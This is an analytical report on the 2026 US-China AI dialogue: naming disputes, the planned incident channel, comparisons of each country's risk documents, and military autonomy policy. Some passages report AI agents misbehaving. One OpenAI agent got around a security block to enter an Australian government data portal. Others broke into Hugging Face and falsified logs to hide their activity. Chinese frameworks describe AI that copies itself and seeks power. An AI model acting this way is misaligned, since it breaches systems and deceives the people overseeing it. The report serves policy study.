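Trump himself claimed less than his staff did. In a post quoted by Mint, he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. That could describe mere politeness, and it falls short of an agreement between the two governments on what to call the technology.

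When asked, the Chinese Foreign Ministry neither confirmed nor denied the American claim. It said that it "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", which allowed Beijing to avoid contradicting Trump in the week of a state visit. It added that AI was developing continuously and that all parties could hold discussions and "seek consensus in light of the latest situation". This was a quiet correction of the White House, because parties that have already agreed do not need to seek consensus.

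China has respected the American term "super intelligence" (SI) but has not adopted it. When Bessent spoke about "SI" in New York in November, the Xinhua report *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) used "artificial intelligence" instead. The English-language press was more receptive to the American term. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) presents it, in quotation marks, as something both countries had accepted.

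The dispute matters because officials could interpret the two terms differently. The Trump administration uses them to mean the same thing, but many researchers use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and no government claims to have one. An official who read "SI incidents" in that sense could conclude that the channel did not cover an ordinary AI system breaking into a bank. "AI incidents" would cover that case, but it would also literally cover a broken chatbot on a shopping website. A definition would solve both problems, but neither government has published one.

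### What the incident channel is supposed to do

The two governments' September texts each describe the channel in one sentence, and most of what else is known comes from Bessent. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state report on his November speech, he said that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving AI. United Daily News likewise wrote of "major" incidents. The September texts use neither "serious" nor "major".

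EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not reveal who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments may have settled these matters privately, since the channel can work without published procedures. But both sides need the same understanding of when to use it, and three hypothetical cases show how hard that could be.

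The simplest case for a warning would be an AI agent that escapes an American company's test environment and gets into a Chinese university's servers. Washington would first have to know about the escape, which depends on the company telling the government quickly. The September texts don't require companies to do so.

If criminals in a third country downloaded a Chinese model and used it to attack American hospitals, the Americans would notice long before anyone in Beijing. Washington would then be using the channel to complain or ask for help rather than to give a warning. EconoTimes describes the alerts as covering incidents that involve the warning side's own models. Under that description, Beijing would have the duty to warn, even though it might not know about the attack.

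In the third and most awkward case, a Chinese laboratory discovers, before releasing a new model, that it gives detailed and accurate help with making a dangerous virus. Nothing has gone wrong yet, so this may not count as an "incident". A warning could be very useful, because American developers might be weeks away from building a model with the same ability. But it would also reveal to a rival what the new model can do. A government that believes it is in a race has a strong reason to stay silent, and it could easily justify doing so because "incident" is such a vague word.

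China's September list also includes a promise, separate from the item on AI, that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If one country's AI-controlled drone crossed into the other's airspace, the officers on duty might have two lines of communication and no published rule on which to use.

Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told CBS News that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make the relationship more durable. The argument is fair, since a permanent line could stay open when relations between the presidents are poor. But the Geneva talks also had working-level officials and the backing of both leaders, and they lasted one round.

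### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent gave the most detailed public description of what Washington wants from the dialogue. He spoke in New York at the 60th anniversary dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a private American organisation that promotes contact between the two countries. According to The Straits Times, he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

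He then said the administration expected the two countries to share best practices in testing advanced models before companies release them and in keeping people in command of the technology. Neither September text had included these subjects. He also mentioned the direct channel for incidents.

The reference to testing is new in the bilateral record. At Bletchley in 2023, China did not join the leaders' session on how to test models, and in Seoul the next year it did not sign the ministerial statement that encouraged outside evaluations. Bessent's proposal is narrower than that session or statement. An exchange of best practices could consist of two delegations giving presentations on how laboratories look for dangerous abilities. It would not oblige anyone to run a test, share a result or delay a release.

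Even slides could be useful if they gave both countries a reliable way to check whether a model can help with a cyberattack, because each could then check its own models without revealing anything to the other. But good tests for dangerous abilities can also show which abilities the testers worry about, and sometimes how to bring them out. Governments might therefore share the general method and keep the hardest test questions secret.

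Bessent was describing what the United States expected, and he also warned that "we should harbor no illusions about the differences" between the two countries.

Xinhua's report on the dinner, by Shi and Liu, includes Bessent's remarks about shared risks and misunderstandings but leaves out model testing, incident warnings and his warning about illusions. The omissions do not prove that Beijing refuses to discuss testing, since the article is a short piece about a gala and gives more space to the organisation's change of president than to AI. But Chinese readers of the report learned only that the two countries were setting up a dialogue, which their government had already told them.

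### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met for the third time in 2026 in Shenzhen, around the annual summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). China's account repeats the themes Xi had raised in Washington in September, when he spoke of preventing misuse and abuse. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi called on the two countries to work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep the technology under human control. "Security risks" is broader than misuse and abuse, since it could include accidents. But this is still Xi's proposal, and the quoted passage does not include a reply from Trump.

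On the American side, the meeting is best known for Bessent's claim about human involvement in military decisions. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks included the claim.

The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen produced no known new text on AI. The Beijing summit had produced an agreement to talk, and the Washington summit a named dialogue and a channel. In Shenzhen the two leaders could have added a definition of an incident or a list of subjects, but if they did, they did not make it public.

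Trump's language on AI changed. In September he wanted to leave AI where it was, with the Justice Department as its guardrail, but on 20 November he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". At the APEC summit he said, "We have to be careful. We have to cherish it." VOA also quotes him calling the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements".

Trump has meanwhile continued to present himself as an opponent of regulation. According to VOA, he declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" super intelligence. This may contradict the promise of guardrails, as Trump is not always consistent, but he gave no details about the guardrails to compare with his earlier position.

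The two positions can be reconciled in one way, however. Trump mostly objects to international bodies making rules that would slow American companies down. An arrangement between two presidents involves no UN agency, and a warning about an accident does not delay the next model. On that reading, he can accept the incident channel and an exchange of testing methods as guardrails, but not a shared limit on what companies may build. Bessent's version of the military understanding would also fit, because it restricts how armed forces use AI without restricting the industry.

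This would make "joint guardrails" fairly modest. Xi's call for human control over AI in general could require much more, for instance that developers stop work on a system they cannot reliably correct. Chinese officials have not said it does, and have not publicly proposed such a rule to Washington.

### The round due in November and the G20

Under the September texts, the next exchange was due by or in November. United Daily News reported that the two governments had formally confirmed a round for 27 November. Officials were preparing for it within the trade consultation mechanism and had met several times, online and in person, to discuss the agenda and participants.

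Neither government is publicly known to have reported that the meeting took place or what it produced, but it is too early to conclude that it was cancelled. After the September round, Xinhua published one sentence the next day, and the Commerce Ministry confirmed the meeting only four days later. A short technical meeting with nothing to announce could easily go unreported for longer.

The governments could also claim to have kept their word without holding a separate session for officials. The Korea Times took the "next exchange" to mean the expected meeting between Trump and Xi. If Washington reads the sentence that way, a few minutes of talk about AI in Shenzhen would have been enough. China's list is harder to read that way, because it puts the sentence about the next exchange directly after the one that sets up the dialogue. Still, "exchange" is vague, and the only firm date in the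 September texts depends on what it means.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in December, when the United States hosts the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. Both governments said in September that the leaders intended to attend each other's summits, and the Straits Times reported in November that the meeting was expected. No AI agenda for the meeting is publicly known.

The trade truce between the two countries would have expired on 10 November, but the governments extended it by only two months, to January 2027. Bessent told reporters that the extension would leave more time to negotiate a broader agreement. Neither government has announced an office or staff for the AI dialogue, which meets under the same mechanism as the trade talks. If those talks broke down in January, He and Bessent would need another reason to meet and discuss AI.

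## Risks named in both countries' own laws and policy documents

A government's domestic documents are a useful check on the joint texts it signs, because it doesn't have to satisfy other signatories when it writes rules for its own agencies and companies. If officials in Washington and Beijing separately warn of the same danger at home, their shared statements probably reflect more than politeness. But parallel warnings are not an agreement. Each government can guard against a danger without ever discussing it with the other, and each may suspect the other of being its source.

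### How researchers compare the documents

To compare the two countries' documents, researchers first decide which ones to include. They then label each passage that names a risk, usually from a fixed list with entries such as bias or privacy. Finally, they decide how similar the American and Chinese passages under each label are. All three steps depend on judgement. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies at Georgetown University, gives its copy of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, issued by TC260, ten labels for risks and 18 for ways of governing AI. A second editor had not yet checked these labels.

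*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in their original languages. The documents were collected in April 2024 and exclude international declarations, so the Bletchley Declaration could not inflate the overlap. The researchers adapted AGORA's labels and added one for "dangerous capabilities", such as helping to build weapons or evading human control. Two of them independently rated the overlap on each subject and settled their differences by discussion. "Strong" meant that nearly all the material agreed, "moderate" that there was agreement but also important differences, and "weak" that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

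| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Weak robustness; bias; decisions that people cannot explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; evaluations; adversarial testing |
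| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The two risks with strong overlap are ones any software buyer would recognise. Overlap on dangerous capabilities got only a moderate rating, which averages very different results. Siddiqui and colleagues found "quite strong overlap" on chemical and biological weapons, little Chinese recognition of AI's power to persuade people, and only some Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or escape human oversight.

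The study also mixes company and government texts. Chinese companies wrote 13 of the 30 Chinese documents and supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese quotations. Only 82 came from documents the study classes as issued by the Communist Party or the state. On the American side, 161 of 189 quotations came from the executive branch, many of them from Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. On some subjects, the study compares a white paper from Alibaba or Tencent with a US presidential order. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that company papers do not fully represent national policy, but included them because large companies help to write standards and show how rules work in practice. That is reasonable for a study looking for topics to discuss, but it makes the results weaker evidence of what the Chinese government thinks.

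Two government-backed tests with the same label can measure different things. CAICT, a Chinese research institute with links to the state, checked how models handled hazardous chemicals, but at first it classified this under "content security", beside gambling and pornography. Biden's order concerned how much help a model gives beyond what someone could already find on the internet. A chatbot that recited a poison's formula from a school textbook could fail the Chinese test without worrying the Americans. They would worry much more about a chatbot that explained why a culture of bacteria kept dying, even though its answer might contain no forbidden words.

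Zeng and colleagues (2024) had already used a different method in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, drawing their labels from the documents instead of starting with a list. They sorted 314 risks from eight government texts and 16 company policies. Five of the government texts came from China, two from the European Union and only one, Biden's order, from the United States. Zeng and colleagues count seven broader risk categories common to all three jurisdictions but list ten, including automated decisions, discrimination, misrepresentation and unfair market practices. None of the ten is about biological weapons or a system that escapes human control, but the method would also have left out any risk that the United States and China shared if the European Union did not mention it.

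The two studies disagree about privacy. AIR 2024 counts it as a shared concern. Beijing Review (2026), a Chinese state magazine, does too, and lists personal data first among the concerns of lawmakers in both countries. Siddiqui and colleagues rate the overlap as weak. This is partly because AIR 2024 records whether a risk appears in a document, while Siddiqui and colleagues asked whether both sides understood it in the same way. They also examined only documents about AI, which excluded China's Personal Information Protection Law, so their sample may understate Chinese concern about privacy.

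Studies that gather quotations can also mislead by mixing official and unofficial statements. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) places the Bletchley Declaration beside a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings between scientists. The scientists warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity", a stronger warning than the declaration's. Americans and Chinese were involved in both texts, but the two governments endorsed only the declaration.

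### Which documents apply now

Both coding studies were finished by mid-2024, before China published its main list of AI risks and before Donald Trump returned to office. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. That April, his budget office replaced Biden's rules on how federal agencies use AI, though it kept requirements for testing and human oversight of "high-impact" uses. The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, remained in place. In America's AI Action Plan, issued in July 2025, the White House told officials to remove references to misinformation, diversity policies and climate change from the NIST guide.

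Much of Siddiqui and colleagues' evidence on the American side thus comes from a document that is no longer in force. They argue that American policy has changed less than this suggests, citing export controls, work on international standards and a continued willingness to talk to Beijing. But none of these shows that the Trump administration worries about the same risks as Biden's did.

The closest Chinese counterpart is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*, published on 9 September 2024. TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, produced the framework to carry out Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative. Version 2.0, published a year later, adds safety guidelines covering an AI system's whole life cycle, from development to use, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Both versions are guidance, so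 companies are not legally required to follow them.

| Risk | China's framework | Biden's order (revoked) | AI Action Plan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons and cyberattacks | Named in both versions | Named | Named |
| Loss of control | Named in both versions, with more emphasis in 2.0 | Named, as models that evade human control | Calls for research on controlling AI, but describes no loss of control |
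| Unreliable or opaque systems | Named in both versions | Named | Named |

### Help with weapons and cyberattacks

China's framework and Biden's order are most alike on this danger. The order covered models that could make it much easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Version 1.0 of the framework, published just over ten months later, warns that AI could help non-experts do the same four things with nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Both texts then cover automated methods of finding and exploiting software flaws. The most likely explanation is that the Chinese drafters had read the American order, or something based on it. If so, the resemblance shows that they found the American description of the danger acceptable, but not that they reached it independently.

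The AI Action Plan kept this concern. It says the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks in cyberattacks and weapons development, and calls for the government to test for them. It also warns that AI could help malicious people make dangerous pathogens. This danger appears in American documents from both administrations and in both versions of the Chinese framework.

China has been less consistent in the standards that companies use to check their services. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a 2024 version of TC260's safety standard for generative AI mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but that a later draft left them out. They do not say why. The standard also mentioned the use of AI to write malware.

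The two governments disagree more about who might misuse the technology. American officials worry about terrorists and criminals, but also about "countries of concern", and Washington restricts some investment in Chinese AI for that reason. Beijing can join an effort to keep weapons knowledge from terrorists, but not one that treats China as a threat. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore suggested talks on keeping advanced AI from non-state actors, a subject Bessent raised in 2026.

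Anyone can download open models, change them and remove their safeguards. Version 2.0 of the Chinese framework warns that such models make misuse easier to spread, although most leading Chinese developers release open models. The AI Action Plan encourages American companies to publish open models, partly to compete with China's. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that the talks cover cyber threats and weapons-related misuse but leave out open-source policy. That would avoid a dispute over industrial policy, but it would also exclude the route to misuse that Chinese experts have singled out.

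### Loss of control

Siddiqui and colleagues wrote in 2024 that models acting on their own, copying themselves or evading oversight were "undeniably" a much more widely discussed issue in the United States. Biden's order covered models that could evade human control through deception. A few months after the researchers finished coding the documents, version 1.0 of the Chinese framework described a future AI that might acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. This risk appeared under ethics, after a long list of more ordinary risks. Version 2.0 gave the subject more weight, and Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count loss of control among the framework's growing concerns.

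American documents, by contrast, moved away from discussing loss of control. The AI Action Plan calls for research on how models work and how to control them, but the reason it gives is that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It does not discuss systems that resist correction. By late 2025, China's main risk document discussed loss of control more than America's main AI policy document did.

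Bessent has since proposed uncontrollable AI agents as a topic for the dialogue with Beijing, and there are now real cases to discuss. Chinese state broadcaster CCTV News reported in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent gathering Australian health data hit a security block and then found a way into a government institute's data portal. OpenAI noticed in August and told the Australians on 10 September. A topic proposed for talks is weaker evidence of policy than a written commitment to act.

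In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. However, some readers may take it as the journal's own view, and the article does not call for slowing development. It is better evidence that the Party allows discussion of the subject than of what Chinese negotiators would accept.

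### Unreliable and opaque systems

The two governments agree most readily that AI makes mistakes and that people often cannot tell why. NIST defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure", and Siddiqui and colleagues found that China's industry ministry uses the term in much the same way. *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a summary of version 1.0 by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, lists poor interpretability, weak robustness and "hallucinated" output, meaning falsehoods that a model presents as fact. The AI Action Plan also says that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer.

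American documents tend to treat explainability as something better tools can improve, while Chinese ones more often present opacity as built into the technology. Chinese documents also tend to place responsibility on the company that provides a service to the public. These differences in emphasis seem unlikely to prevent officials from comparing tests.

Reliability is easy to discuss partly because it need not involve military secrets. Siddiqui and colleagues propose technical talks, perhaps at the International Organization for Standardization, that would cover the safety of commercial products but not national security. Companies in both countries sell abroad and would benefit from common tests. But an ordinary mistake can still be dangerous in military use. CCTV News relays a CNN report that an American military patrol prepared to board a merchant ship after a chatbot had helped an analyst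 misidentify its cargo as nuclear material. An officer checked the intelligence again before the boarding. A hallucination of that kind would matter to both governments, but rules for commercial products would not cover it.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". English speakers usually distinguish safety, which is about whether a system causes harm, from security, which is about whether it can withstand attack. NIST's framework has a separate entry for each. A Chinese document can use *anquan* to cover both without having to specify which is meant.

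The Chinese word *anquan* can be translated as either "safety" or "security". It appears twice in the title of China's national standard for generative AI services, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The full English title continues "Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services", so Georgetown's translators used "security" the first time and "safety" the second. They also used "Safety" for the standard's 2024 predecessor, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), but Zeng and colleagues call that document "Basic Security Requirements", and a reader could easily take the two titles for different rules.

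The Chinese term *anquan* also covers political content. Sheehan and Singer note the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on "information content" alongside the newer concerns in version 2.0. Zeng and colleagues found that only Chinese rules named disruption of the social order as a risk. The 2024 standard lists 31 risks in training data and generated content, including ethnic hatred and gender discrimination. A Chinese official who says that a model passed its *anquan* tests may mean mainly that it does not produce banned content, while an American listener may think the tests were about bioweapons.

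The AI Action Plan treats some of the same behaviour as a fault. It asks officials to examine Chinese models for censorship and for answers that follow the Party's talking points. Refusing to discuss a banned political subject could therefore help a model pass a Chinese *anquan* test and make it look suspect to an American evaluator.

*Anquan* can cover American policy. The consultancy's list of risks in version 1.0 includes disruption of the global supply chain, and the 2024 standard added a security assessment of the hardware and software that Chinese models run on. A Chinese official could therefore raise American export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips, as an AI *anquan* issue. An American official who had come to discuss runaway agents might see that as changing the subject.

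American usage has shifted too. Siddiqui and colleagues write that the Trump administration avoids the word "safety", and quote Vice President JD Vance's remark that nobody will win the AI future by "hand-wringing" about it. In 2025 the US government dropped the word from the name of its AI Safety Institute, and Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of its institute. The most natural Chinese translation of both words is *anquan*, so the British change is not visible in Chinese. CCTV News reports that on 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

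Similarly, the *Qiushi* article uses a phrase usually translated as "intelligence explosion", which some Chinese readers understand more loosely, as something like a "burst" of intelligence. In English, "intelligence explosion" usually means AI that rapidly improves itself, so the translation can make the article sound more technical than it does to those readers.

### Liu Chong's proposal for common risk terms

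Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held unofficial talks on AI since 2019. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, they proposed 20 terms about AI risk, and each side wrote its own definitions of the same nine, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Separate definitions are less ambitious than a single agreed one but probably more honest, because they show officials where they would misunderstand each other.

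In late September 2026, days after Trump and Xi announced their incident channel, Liu Chong proposed that the governments themselves develop a common language. He directs a research centre on technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. His ideas appear in 최's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a South Korean report that credits the South China Morning Post.

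Liu Chong posed three questions for the two countries to answer together: how much independent action by an AI system counts as dangerous autonomy, which kinds of model behaviour are security incidents, and at what point a developer should slow down or stop training as the risk grows. The two countries have no shared idea of when to use the incident channel, and answering the second question would help them form one. The third question goes beyond terminology, because any answer would imply a limit on what companies may build.

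He argued that the technology changes too fast for fixed "red lines" between safe and dangerous, and preferred a system that adjusts the response as the risk changes. Siddiqui and colleagues, citing unofficial talks between scientists, had suggested that the two governments might be able to agree on red lines. A fixed line is easier for an outsider to check, but it can quickly go out of date. A flexible system avoids that problem but gives a government more room to decide that a risk is not yet serious.

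Liu Chong said that the two countries did not need to adopt the same industrial policy or share core technology and model parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. That makes his proposal easier for both to consider, but it is less even-handed on disclosure. He wanted American companies to take the lead in publishing information about risks, because many leading American models are closed, and he called for closer supervision of the companies at the frontier. US officials could fairly ask what Chinese laboratories would disclose in return.

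His institute's link to the security ministry suggests that the proposal is acceptable in official circles, but does not make it government policy. Other Chinese experts have suggested starting from a list that neither government wrote. A CISS commentary recommends the categories in the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and wider effects on society. Caixin Global's *As AI Risks Rise, China and US Search for Different Guardrails* (2026) uses much the same categories. They would be easy to accept, but they are too broad to settle whether an AI agent breaking into a server is serious enough for one government to contact the other.

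## What each government has done to carry out the shared statements

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly changed a military rule, a weapons programme or a testing procedure to keep a commitment to the other on AI. This has limited significance because the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons required nothing new and the promises of September and November 2026 are only weeks old. But some American conduct on military AI seems at odds with the shared statements, and very little is public about China's conduct.

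### Nuclear decisions

The United States had promised human control over nuclear decisions two years before Biden and Xi met in Lima, so that promise is not evidence that the meeting changed anything. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy, already contained a broader commitment that covered "informing and executing" such decisions.

Five weeks after Lima, Biden signed the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which wrote a similar principle into law. The act makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. Congress had been working on the bill for months before Lima, so it was probably not responding to the leaders' statements there. The wording ("should") is mild and the clause carries no penalty, but a president cannot repeal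 it alone, so it is harder to abandon than anything either leader said in Lima.

Trump has probably removed a different safeguard. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25, on the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies, along with a framework that banned certain uses. The framework banned removing humans from the nuclear actions described in the 2022 review. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which rescinded and replaced Biden's memorandum and its "associated guidance", according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). That guidance probably includes the framework, in which case the explicit ban is no longer in force.

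The new memorandum requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, and requires the Pentagon to adopt systems that respect the chain of command. Neither rule is specific to nuclear weapons. The change is weak evidence that the US has acted against the shared statements, because the 2024 law still applies and nobody has reported an American plan to let AI decide on a launch.

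China has published much less. Its government has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and repeated the promise in an arms control white paper in November 2025. A country that keeps this promise has less need for an automatic launch system than one that plans to strike first. But the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a move towards "early warning counterstrike", which means launching after detecting an attack but before the missiles land. Chinese leaders would then have only minutes to decide, and would be more tempted to rely on a machine's advice. These assessments come from a rival government, and they do not establish that China uses AI for such warnings.

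China has published no law or doctrine on AI in nuclear command that outsiders could compare with the American texts. There is no public evidence that it has taken steps to carry out the Lima sentence or acted against it.

### American rules on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023. Officials must review these weapons to ensure that their design allows commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not specify what level is appropriate or ban autonomous weapons as a class.

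In NSPM-11, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Mondaq suggested that the update could radically change the American approach. The deadline passed in early September 2026, but no new version was public by early December, so the 2023 text apparently still applies.

Pentagon officials approved a revision of the doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg reporters later saw a copy, and their report, which NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a new chapter on the future. According to the doctrine, a human currently initiates each action, but the drafters foresee a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". They write that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

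The same document warns commanders against relying too much on AI without human oversight, which it says "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas". When Bloomberg asked about the document, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. Both accounts can be true, since the official was describing current practice and the chapter is about the future.

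Whether the doctrine is consistent with the understanding that Bessent described in November depends on which of his phrases one uses. For example, a general might approve an air campaign at dawn, after which an AI system picks targets and starts each attack for the rest of the day while an officer watches a screen and can stop it. This campaign meets the narrowest version of the understanding because a human was involved in launching the operation. It arguably meets the broadest version too, because the officer is "involved" in every decision, even if only by watching. "Completely autonomous systems" would clearly break the broad version, and would break the ban on autonomy in "major military actions" if a commander used them in one.

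The doctrine does not breach the understanding, because it predates Shenzhen by seven months and includes the most autonomous systems only as a possibility. The next version of Directive 3000.09 will be better evidence of whether the US is carrying out the understanding. If Trump did make Xi a promise about major operations, the directive is the obvious place for the Pentagon to tell American officers about it.

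A dispute with Anthropic shows that the administration does not want outsiders to set limits on how the military uses AI. The company wanted its contract to bar the use of its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Hegseth then sought to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and the company sued, according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

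NSPM-11 applies the same policy to every supplier. Agencies must use contract clauses that prevent any company from blocking or disabling an AI system the military relies on. The policy removes one possible outside check on fully autonomous weapons, but it does not prove that the Pentagon wants them, since a government can reasonably refuse to let a contractor decide how it fights.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

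On 30 September 2026, five days after the White House announced the AI dialogue with China, Hegseth proposed a new military command for drones and robots, the Autonomous Warfare Command. He wants it to have "service-like authorities", which would give it some of the control over people, money and purchasing that the Army or the Navy has. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* quotes him as saying that the lesson of Ukraine is the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt".

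The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command needs authorisation from Congress, where a Senate committee has approved a similar proposal as part of the 2027 defence bill, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November orders the organisers to propose a commander to Trump by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October. The memo's signatories wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

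None of this contradicts Bessent's wording. A headquarters that buys drones and trains their operators can keep a person in charge of every operation, and remotely piloted drones have a human pilot throughout. But the command's work may conflict with the broad version of the understanding. Its approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", meaning many cheap machines, and an armed force that flies thousands of drones at once will not have a pilot for each. The more the command succeeds, the harder it will be to involve humans meaningfully in "any military decisions".

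The organisers issued the memo ten days after Bessent's interview. They addressed it to the Pentagon's senior leaders and the heads of the existing commands. Vincent reports nothing in it about the understanding with Xi or about limits on autonomy. Such limits would more naturally appear in the guidance to the forces that the memo ordered by 4 December than in a one-page schedule.

### What is known of Chinese programmes

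China is developing many of the same weapons. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), displayed drones meant to fly beside crewed fighters, large underwater drones and four-legged robots. Chinese military writers expect war to become "intelligentised", with AI used in everything from reconnaissance to command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told Voice of America that the PLA wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an opponent does.

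If Liao's account is correct, China faces much the same problem as the United States. An army that uses AI to decide faster than its enemy loses part of that advantage whenever it waits for a person to think. Liao wants clear rules on which decisions humans must make, to guard against automation bias in wartime.

China has not published an equivalent of Directive 3000.09, and outsiders cannot tell from a parade who chooses a drone's targets. China's general position is that acceptable weapons stay under human control, but outsiders have not seen any orders that turn this position into rules for Chinese officers. Beijing has not announced a new order since Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship. The plan could include military AI, but neither government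 has published one.

### What an incident channel needs

The channel for AI incidents is the most practical of the commitments. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, told VOA that for it to work, companies in both countries would have to report serious incidents to their own governments. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. Triolo added that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well the governments protected sensitive information.

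The threshold for a call could vary a lot. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack by an AI system that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent read a few files in a Chinese university's library catalogue without authorisation, that would require a call under Triolo's threshold but not under Chan's.

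Triolo's threshold would give earlier warnings, because agents usually enter a system before they damage it. It could also produce so many calls that officials stopped paying attention. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, wanted a separate, faster route for alerting both leaders if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

The government receiving a call would also have to believe it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, pointed out that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. The easiest way would be to share logs of what the agent did, and perhaps the instructions it had received. But logs can mislead. According to VOA, the OpenAI agents that broke into the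 AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 falsified logs to try to hide their activity.

Companies and governments also have reason to keep such records to themselves, because a log of a break-in contains some of what others need to repeat it. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of software and network equipment to report newly discovered flaws to the industry ministry within two days. American officials worry that China's security services then use these flaws for spying. They might hesitate to send Beijing details of an unrepaired flaw that an American AI agent had exploited. Chinese officials could have the same worry, since American intelligence agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use.

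### Who has to report an incident now

Neither country has a national rule that requires AI developers to report every serious incident involving their models, but each has rules that cover part of the problem.

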